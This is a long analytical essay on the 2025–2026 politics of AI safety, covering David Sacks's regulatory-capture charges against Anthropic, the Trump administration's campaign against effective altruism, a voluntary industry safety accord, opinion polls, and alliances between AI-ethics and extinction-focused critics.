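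Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 only because Congress was too slow. He said the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to damage them.

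This is a good reply to the claim that SB 53 would crush small companies, though Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, since small developers of very large models still have to publish something. It is a weaker reply to the argument about free models, because a company that rents out its own models would gain if its customers had fewer free ones. SB 53 does little to discourage anyone from publishing a model, but other laws might. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that readers should be sceptical when someone with so much money at stake asks for aggressive regulation. That is fair, and Sacks's background in venture capital calls for the same scepticism, as Axios noted.

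Sacks's second charge was much less plausible. California's legislators had begun the 2024 session with more than 50 bills on AI, many about subjects unrelated to Anthropic's warnings, such as deepfakes.

Sacks's choice of target also suggests that other quarrels mattered. Altman had signed the statement on extinction and asked Congress for licensing, which Clark opposed, so judging by 2023, OpenAI was the better example of a company using fear to seek protection. But by 2025 OpenAI regularly attended White House technology events. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president, and Anthropic had criticised the administration's plan to suspend state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Party politics and the fight over state laws are enough to explain why Sacks attacked Anthropic. The capture argument let him present the attack as a defence of small businesses.

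Sacks and Amodei were still arguing in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker claimed on Sacks's podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, and Amodei answered that whether a rule helps big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because the computing power it needs is expensive, but said he tried to propose rules that slowed the largest companies and helped smaller ones.

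Sacks then changed his argument. He wrote that any regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and that models would have to wait for approval while Chinese companies went ahead. Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. He also compared AI companies to restaurants. Big chains probably find hygiene rules easier to follow than small cafés do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison answers Sacks only in part, because opening a café costs far less than $100 million.

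Sacks mainly accused one company of pursuing a business strategy, but a month later, Scribner reports, Trump's officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

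## What happened when the Trump administration made effective altruism its target?

The campaign against effective altruism began as a reply to AI executives. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies should slow work on their most advanced models. He warned that rogue AI agents might otherwise take over the whole internet, perhaps within six months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of three rival companies backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

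Congressional elections were 51 days away, and legislators were already pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Late that night David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". He had accused Anthropic of much the same in 2025, but this time he proposed a reasonable test, because a company that slows down at its own expense is not using the law to hurt smaller rivals.

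### "Hoax"

On Sunday, during a visit to Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. On Monday he escalated in posts on his site Truth Social, which Stan (2026) describes in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He wrote that the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice-President JD Vance and Johnson supported him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

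Sacks suspected the executives wanted rules that would enrich them, while Trump thought the rules could ruin them. Both can be right only if the executives hoped for mild rules and risked getting severe ones. Trump's point would also normally be a reason to believe the executives, because people who ask for laws that might bankrupt them are less likely to be lying for profit than people who ask to be left alone.

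The Trump administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026). By Tuesday, the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On Wednesday, Mathur reports, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with his fist raised and a caption saying that the United States would never be "an effective altruist country".

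Sacks made the charge more practical with the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Scribner, he meant organisations linked to effective altruism that push for tougher AI rules and could make America less competitive. Forlini quotes the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". That sounds more like a complaint about a supplier than about a theory of human extinction, and Anthropic had fallen out badly with the administration earlier in the year.

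### Customers go to court

On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal pact among competitors.

American antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers then get less for their money than they would under competition. But each company may decide independently to hold back, even after hearing a rival announce the same decision. Three endorsements of one essay in a single day are therefore weak evidence of a pact, because a company can publicly agree with an essay without committing to anything. The subscribers would need to show that the companies had made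 commitments to one another.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a waiver in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

After the suit, customers could accuse the companies of collusion if they slowed down together, and Sacks could accuse them of regulatory capture if they asked for a law that bound them all. A company could avoid both charges by slowing down alone, but then it would fall behind the others. Like the essayists who lump people together, the subscribers treated rivals who said similar things as partners. But the subscribers have to prove their claim in court, where they will need more evidence than similar statements.

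### The memo and the dinner

Trump's allies then focused on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 24 September that a memo on effective altruism was circulating in the White House. A political adviser to Trump who did not work there wrote it. The memo says the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, along with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a foundation that funded AI safety work. It calls these ties "The Anthropic knot".

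The memo also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried and lists causes likely to horrify conservatives, such as abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds. It doesn't directly connect Amodei to these causes, but a reader who starts with his family's ties to the movement and finishes with abortion and Bankman-Fried may not notice that.

It also gets an important part of the history wrong. Effective altruism dates from 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. The movement has real personal and financial ties to Anthropic, but Amodei was not one of the movement's founders.

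*트럼프, AI 수장들과 회동⋯'속도조절론' 머리 맞댄다* (정, 2026), an article from the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that Amodei had dinner with Trump at the White House three days after the story appeared. Months earlier, officials had advised against such a meeting because, one told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Trump either did not accept the memo's description of Amodei or did not let it prevent a deal.

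### A "morally binding" accord

The deal came on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company would adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The commitments were voluntary, though the accord said that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

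Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding" and talked of appointing about ten people to oversee it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying of the arrangement, "They're going to be policing each other." Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

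Earlier that day Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. Yet the accord includes outside audits, one of the requirements in California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed two years earlier. The accord's audits are much weaker than a legal requirement, because a company can abandon a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient. Still, an administration that really thought the danger was a hoax would have had little reason to ask for audits, except to calm the public.

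The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". A company can have commercial reasons to hold back a faulty product, but the halt went some way towards meeting Sacks's challenge, since it was the sort of costly step he had said would show the executives were serious.

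### The administration's case

Trump's officials argued that slowing AI development would help China and damage the economy, and that a small, unelected group had too much influence over policy. None of these arguments depends on what effective altruists believe about unrelated issues such as shrimp welfare.

Trump sees AI as a race in which there is no "second place". Johnson said that pausing AI or regulating it too heavily could leave America behind China, though he accepted a need for transparency and oversight. Amodei takes the same danger seriously. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, above all China's, because otherwise projects linked to the Communist Party would overtake them. So he and the administration disagree about how large the lead is and whether to give up some of it for safety. Trump's reason for refusing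 to slow down was that America was "leading by a lot", but a large lead would make a slowdown less risky. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) suggests that treating technological leadership as a national security matter lets the administration present any slowdown as dangerous.

The economic argument is simpler. Spending on data centres had sped up growth and raised share prices, and the higher share prices encouraged richer Americans to spend more. Trump called AI and its data centres the greatest "Economic Development Engine in History", and Forlini reports fears in the administration that a slowdown could sink the stock market. Anyone who proposes a slowdown should count these real costs, but they have no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

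Hegseth and the memo's author framed the argument as one about influence. Voters did not choose Amodei or the donors who fund AI safety groups, and it's reasonable to ask why such people should decide how fast an elected government's most important industry grows. But the administration objected to unelected influence mainly when it favoured caution. Huang and Musk, who were also unelected, sat on either side of Trump at the lunch on 29 September, and *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026), an earlier report by Rugaber and colleagues, notes that Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the fear of runaway AI.

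Anthropic has mostly answered by denying the connection. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she did not "identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the character of Anthropic's AI, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said he isn't a member, and he has started promoting AI's benefits. These denials may well accurately describe how the three see themselves. But denying the connection doesn't challenge the idea that a link with effective altruism would discredit a warning, and it leaves the movement to defend itself.

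Effective altruists could accept some of the memo's description. They send money to foreigners because a donation saves more lives in poor countries. Some also care about shrimp, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled "Yes, shrimp matter". But someone can think shrimp matter without thinking they matter more than families. And a person with very strange views about shrimp could still be right about whether engineers can control a powerful AI.

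### Two ways to dismiss a warning

Left-wing critics had been attacking effective altruism for years, but the administration attacked it on different grounds. In October, Gyauch-Lewis was still treating the movement as the Silicon Valley elite's excuse for oligarchy, while the memo's author calls it a fringe collective out of touch with mainstream America. The left's version puts people who fear AI in the same camp as those who want to speed it up. Trump's officials could hardly do that, since they wanted to speed it up themselves. They instead reduced a widespread worry about AI to the creed of one unpopular group, which is the single-movement claim.

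Critics on the left and the memo cite much of the same evidence, including Bankman-Fried, the grants, and the people who moved between foundations and AI companies. The critics use these ties to argue that people who fear AI are part of the industry, while the memo cites them as evidence that such people control part of it.

In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, written for the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) calls the AI safety organisations a "clan" with shared financial interests as well as shared beliefs. A left-wing critic of the industry might have written the same. He is right that Bankman-Fried's company invested heavily in Anthropic. But he makes a large concession when he grants that some of the alarm is "certainly organic". If some people worry about AI without the clan's influence, exposing the clan doesn't show whether their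 worry is justified.

In both versions critics judge a warning by who gives it. This works badly when people with nothing else in common give the same warning, though it is a sensible way to decide how far to trust someone's word. Musk and Altman are long-standing enemies, and neither is a product of effective altruism in the way the memo describes. Curi and Caputo call AI safety a bipartisan issue, and quote a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who thinks effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". Dislike of the movement isn't confined to one party, and it evidently doesn't determine someone's views on AI.

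Effective altruism was still a convenient target. Most of its members lean left, and in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, three-quarters were white and the average age was 32. Few American voters would see themselves in that description. She thinks the administration attacked the movement to discredit a broader anxiety before it led to legislation.

### Did it change anyone's mind?

Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A single poll can't show growth, and this one was taken too early to measure the campaign's effect. It appeared on 16 September, but Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 people between the 13th and the 15th. Trump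 posted about the hoax on the 14th, and the attacks on effective altruism had barely started by the 15th. The poll is better treated as a rough picture of opinion before the campaign, just after the executives' warnings.

Public opinion gave the administration a bad starting point. Seventeen per cent of respondents thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Forty-eight per cent said AI was already good enough and development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

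Public First also asked about the motives of AI leaders who warn of extinction, which CBS had not done in May. About half of Americans said the leaders genuinely believed the warnings, roughly twice the 26 per cent who said they were marketing to make AI products look powerful or important. Someone can sincerely believe a warning that also helps business, so the poll may have forced some people to choose between two answers they agreed with.

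To measure the campaign's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question just before 12 September and again some weeks later. Quinnipiac polled Americans about AI in March and September, but even if the questions were identical, any change over those six months could also reflect the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown, all of which were likely to increase worry. Even if worry rose, the campaign could have limited the increase.

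Polls published after the campaign began rule out a dramatic success. The Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September and AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) both found clear majorities still uneasy about AI. Later in October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), found that 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society and 42 per cent good. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres.

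The questions differ too much for the results to form a trend. But any of these results would be unlikely if the president had persuaded most of the country that the danger was a hoax.

If Trump persuaded only his own supporters, the gap between the parties should have widened. The table shows the party differences in Public First's poll and in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which is based on interviews from the week after his posts.

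| Interviews | Answer | Harris voters or Democrats | Independents | Trump voters or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 September (Public First) | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | – | 60% |
| 13–15 September (Public First) | Pause development | 58% | – | 44% |
| 18–21 September (YouGov) | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |

The gap is 10 points on the first question, 14 on the second and 24 on the third, but the two pollsters' results aren't directly comparable. Public First grouped people by how they voted in 2024, and YouGov grouped them by party. "Very serious" is also a more demanding answer than "at least a moderate risk", and Republicans may have been less willing to give it all along. YouGov would have needed to ask its own question before the campaign to show whether Republicans moved toward the administration's position within a week.

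Six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 44 per cent wanted a pause. The poll was taken mostly before anyone told them that these were the views of a left-wing movement. The single-movement claim described these voters least accurately, and the campaign had to change their minds or at least keep them quiet.

AI may even have hurt the Republicans. On 29 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71 per cent of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. Democrats led Republicans by 51 per cent to 39. Quinnipiac's analyst noted that independents sided with Democrats on AI and other issues, though most disapproved of Democrats in Congress. Trump did not soften his tone. In October, Kyrylenko objected in the right-wing magazine The New American that technological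 ambitions do not override constitutional rights (*Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, 2026). Democrats won the elections in November, though Americans were also voting on the economy and much else. Reuters reported that investors worried the result would slow the construction of data centres.

### What the government did

The administration's policy was always stricter than its talk of a hoax suggested. In June, three months before the campaign, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An executive order that month set up a "voluntary framework" for the government to see top models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, which critics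 in 2023 had accused effective altruists of wanting. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. Axios, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), reported that the commission then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. The commission had opened the investigation in the summer and was also pursuing OpenAI, which weakens the case for seeing it as the administration's punishment of Amodei.

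The executives kept speaking publicly despite the campaign. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), written by Jared Kaplan. The company published its own figures and offered to collaborate, but Kaplan argued that companies could easily game such a measure.

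## Has lumping kept critics of AI from working together?

People who fear extinction from AI and people who worry about its present harms have often treated each other as opponents, though both want governments to restrain AI companies. Their best-known quarrel began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause and some of the researchers cited in the letter objected.

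### The letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter urged governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people, including Elon Musk, eventually signed it.

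The letter combined both groups' worries. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take even fulfilling jobs, and whether they should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humans. The footnote supporting its claim that AI poses profound risks cited both "Stochastic Parrots", the paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

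Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major did not want to be associated with that group. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a statement in which they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and noted that they had already made some of them in their own paper. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations, and they rejected the longtermism behind the letter.

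| Subject | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | New authorities dedicated to AI | Rules that force companies to be transparent |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same |
| Harm caused by AI | Legal liability | Accountability for the companies responsible |
| Work | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices |
| Training of larger models | A pause of at least six months | No pause requested |
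| Technical safety research | Public funding | No funding requested |

A legislature could have found plenty to put in a bill in the first three rows. Mitchell objected mostly to the letter's assumptions and the people behind it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and told a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI". The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk soon founded an AI company of his own, which gave some support to her suspicion.

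Mitchell's remark comes close to the advertising claim. That sort of lumping probably made the quarrel more bitter, but it wasn't needed to start one. Gebru and her colleagues thought the "powerful digital minds" in the letter were imaginary. Because signing an open letter means endorsing its reasons as well as its demands, they would have had grounds to refuse even if the institute had never taken money from Musk.

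The quarrel did not stop every joint effort. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a letter proposing three US policies to deal with both present harms and emerging threats. But its title called for licensing, which Deborah Raji, another researcher concerned with present harms, was opposing in Washington that month.

### What divides the researchers

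Bristow and colleagues try to mend the divide by describing it fairly. They call the two sides Ethics and Alignment, and stress that both are stereotypes that fit few real people. They trace much of the dispute to disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Alignment researchers generally expect people will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while Ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future.

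The disagreement about the danger leads to others, including how far each side believes the other is acting in good faith. Someone who thinks rogue AI is practically impossible will wonder why an intelligent person keeps warning about it, and money is an obvious explanation. So the divide may be part of what causes the lumping, and evidence about motives won't do much to stop it while the two sides still disagree about the danger.

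The two sides also have different values and some old grievances. Alignment research tends to aim at the good of the greatest number, including future people, while Ethics research gives priority to people who are already badly off. Ethics researchers complain that their opponents have dismissed bias as a "pet issue" and that some Ethics researchers' careers suffered because they raised it. Alignment researchers complain that critics mock instead of arguing, for example by calling language models "spicy autocorrect".

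Yet both sides blame competition between companies and weak accountability for much of the trouble, and they support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues worry about what political scientists call sorting, in which people's opinions increasingly come in two fixed bundles. Sorting leaves fewer people who can surprise their own side by vouching for an idea from the other. The essay is a careful reading of published arguments, so it can't show how often the two kinds of researcher work together. Counts of joint papers and citations would be better evidence. The Pulse survey found that ordinary Americans who have one of the two worries tend to have the other.

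Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disputes in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They had language models break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values, then compared hopeful arguments with gloomy ones. On extinction, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence for ever. Yann LeCun agrees with him that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a mistake. Values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, including over whether comfort from a machine counts as real human connection.

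The guests of one podcast are an unusual sample, and the comparison was of optimists with pessimists, not of Ethics with Alignment researchers. Still, it suggests how an alliance might work. People with different forecasts can support the same rule if each has a reason for it that doesn't depend on the other's forecast.

### A ban with many reasons

The October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence gave people several reasons to sign. The statement is 30 words long, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*, and does not mention extinction. The preamble's list of concerns, quoted in Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, starts with "human economic obsolescence", followed by lost freedom, dignity and control, and ends with "even potential human extinction". The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence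 statement of 2023 gave extinction as the only reason.

People could therefore have signed out of concern for jobs, liberty or human survival. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures. The statement is hard to describe as an advertisement for AI companies, because it calls for a ban on the product several of them say they are trying to build.

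The signatories may disagree about whether the ban should ever be lifted, although its text allows for that. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. People who hold that view could campaign beside people who hope to build it safely one day, at least until somebody proposed lifting the ban.

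### Jobs and children first

Some campaigners concluded that extinction was the wrong subject for the public. The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* supports this conclusion, as messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important.

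The three messages on children did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Extinction did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes. Online searches also suggest little interest in the subject. People hardly ever searched for "AI extinction", and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

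The test measures which messages people prefer, so extinction could rank last and still persuade many of them. Three messages are too few to represent a theme. One strange message about an AI therapist lowered the whole score for mental health, and a badly written message could have done the same to extinction. Choosing a message is also different from signing a petition. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs seldom saw that as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction on the evening news.

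Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about everyday harms to create public demand for measures against AI risks in general, including catastrophic ones. An ally could fairly object if campaigners hid the larger aim. For example, a union that joins a campaign about jobs may not want to find that it has been helping a campaign about rogue superintelligence.

Safety groups were trying something similar by the spring of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a fellowship in Berkeley for online video makers. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme that drew 1.8 million views. Green leans towards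 thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", but he was willing to work with ControlAI because he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions. He also interviewed critics of AI hype.

### A declaration without the word "extinction"

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside trade unionists. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute released in March.

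The text calls for protection for children, labels on AI-generated content, a share of the profits for everyone and criminal penalties for some executives. It never uses the word "extinction", but it still covers the safety movement's fears in other terms. The first of its five themes, human control, includes an off-switch for powerful systems and the same conditional ban on superintelligence as in 2025. This is on the first page, so the organisers can't fairly be accused of hiding it.

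They also addressed the charge of regulatory capture by stating in the text that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. This won't satisfy someone who distrusts the organisers' donors, but it commits the signatories to a position that large AI companies have little reason to like.

The list of supporters is the best evidence that the old divisions are not fixed. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, and Malo Bourgon of Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute both signed. The organisations on the list include Effective Altruism Estonia, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the consumer group Public Citizen, and Globaïa, which made the visual guide to the TESCREAL paper. DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are not among them.

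Torres uses hostility to transhumanism to place Yudkowsky close to the accelerationists. In New Orleans, the same hostility helped bring people together. The preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person". An objection to a belief leaves much more room than a label for a whole movement, because it doesn't exclude people who don't hold the belief or are willing to set it aside.

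The institute supported the launch with an advertising campaign in five states, costing up to $8 million. According to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the institute's critics in Silicon Valley and the White House still called its work doomerism. So leaving out the word "extinction" did not prevent that criticism, though it may have made it easier for unions and churches to sign.

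### Sanders and Bannon

Senator Bernie Sanders began with the data centres that AI companies need. In late 2025 he became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on new ones. He planned a bill the following March to stop their construction until Congress regulated AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). Most other Democrats rejected the idea at first. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that candidates across the political spectrum now wanted state-level pauses on data centres, but that possible Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding his proposal to pause AI itself.

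In September he went further and proposed the ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as siding with the "doomers", and noted the rival view that doomerism is another form of hype. Sanders did not seem to mind the association. He combined the warning about extinction with his usual subject, saying that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. He treats the industry's power as a reason to take the warning seriously, while Richard Seymour and other critics on the left treat it as a reason to distrust the warning. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, also put fear of extinction and the industry's "corruption" in a single headline.

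On 15 September, the day after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Future of Life Institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. This time, speakers discussed catastrophe openly. Sanders said that AI might escape human control, and Bannon praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Other sessions covered autonomous weapons and bias against women, and two parents described the conversations their children had with chatbots before dying by suicide.

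Sanders and Bannon both distanced themselves from AI companies by attacking them. Sanders called the executives' promises to slow down "a start, but it's not enough". Bannon said the executives wanted the public to bear the risks while they kept the profits. Neither man treated Dario Amodei's essay as a reason to trust Anthropic, or Amodei's commercial interest as proof that the danger was invented.

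Sanders and Bannon agreed much less about remedies. According to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology. These policies would be hard to combine, since a government trying to isolate China's AI industry would have trouble persuading China to sign a treaty. Sanders also wants Congress to act, while Bannon would prefer an order from the president. Still, in an interview quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Sanders said that many people on the right "have the same concerns that I have".

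The assembly also launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations, which plans to campaign when state legislatures meet in January. Its members will then have to support particular bills, which is harder than agreeing that humans should stay in charge.

### The trouble at Humans First

The clearest case of an accusation harming an alliance involves Humans First, a group that set out to unite left and right against AI companies. Two people at the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026, and the center lent it money. It had a left wing under the progressive organiser Alexander McCoy and a right wing under Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

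At a town hall in a New York church in March, the group's organisers still suggested that AI could outgrow human intelligence and kill everyone, according to Spitfire News. They also asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. When the reporter asked about funding, an organiser said the Center for AI Safety had helped start the group. The reporter brought up the theory that extinction warnings serve as a smokescreen for large AI companies, but did not think the audience had been fooled. People there talked about entry-level jobs and about patients who took their problems to flattering chatbots.

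A month later, the cross-party experiment was over. Humans First became a conservative organisation led by Kremer, and the left wing began to organise separately. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes Kremer's explanation that left and right "operate in completely different ways". Critics on the right gave a different explanation. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the group "astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots campaign, and argues that effective altruists needed a group that conservatives would not recognise as an effective altruist project.

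Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* concludes that such criticism seems to have played a significant role in the change. This is plausible because Trump distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats, and he listened to several of the critics. But it isn't proven, and at least one of the attacks Transformer describes, about the group's use of a progressive fundraising platform, came in June, after the change. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million. Kremer's explanation may also be true, since her supporters and McCoy's disagreed about nearly everything except AI.

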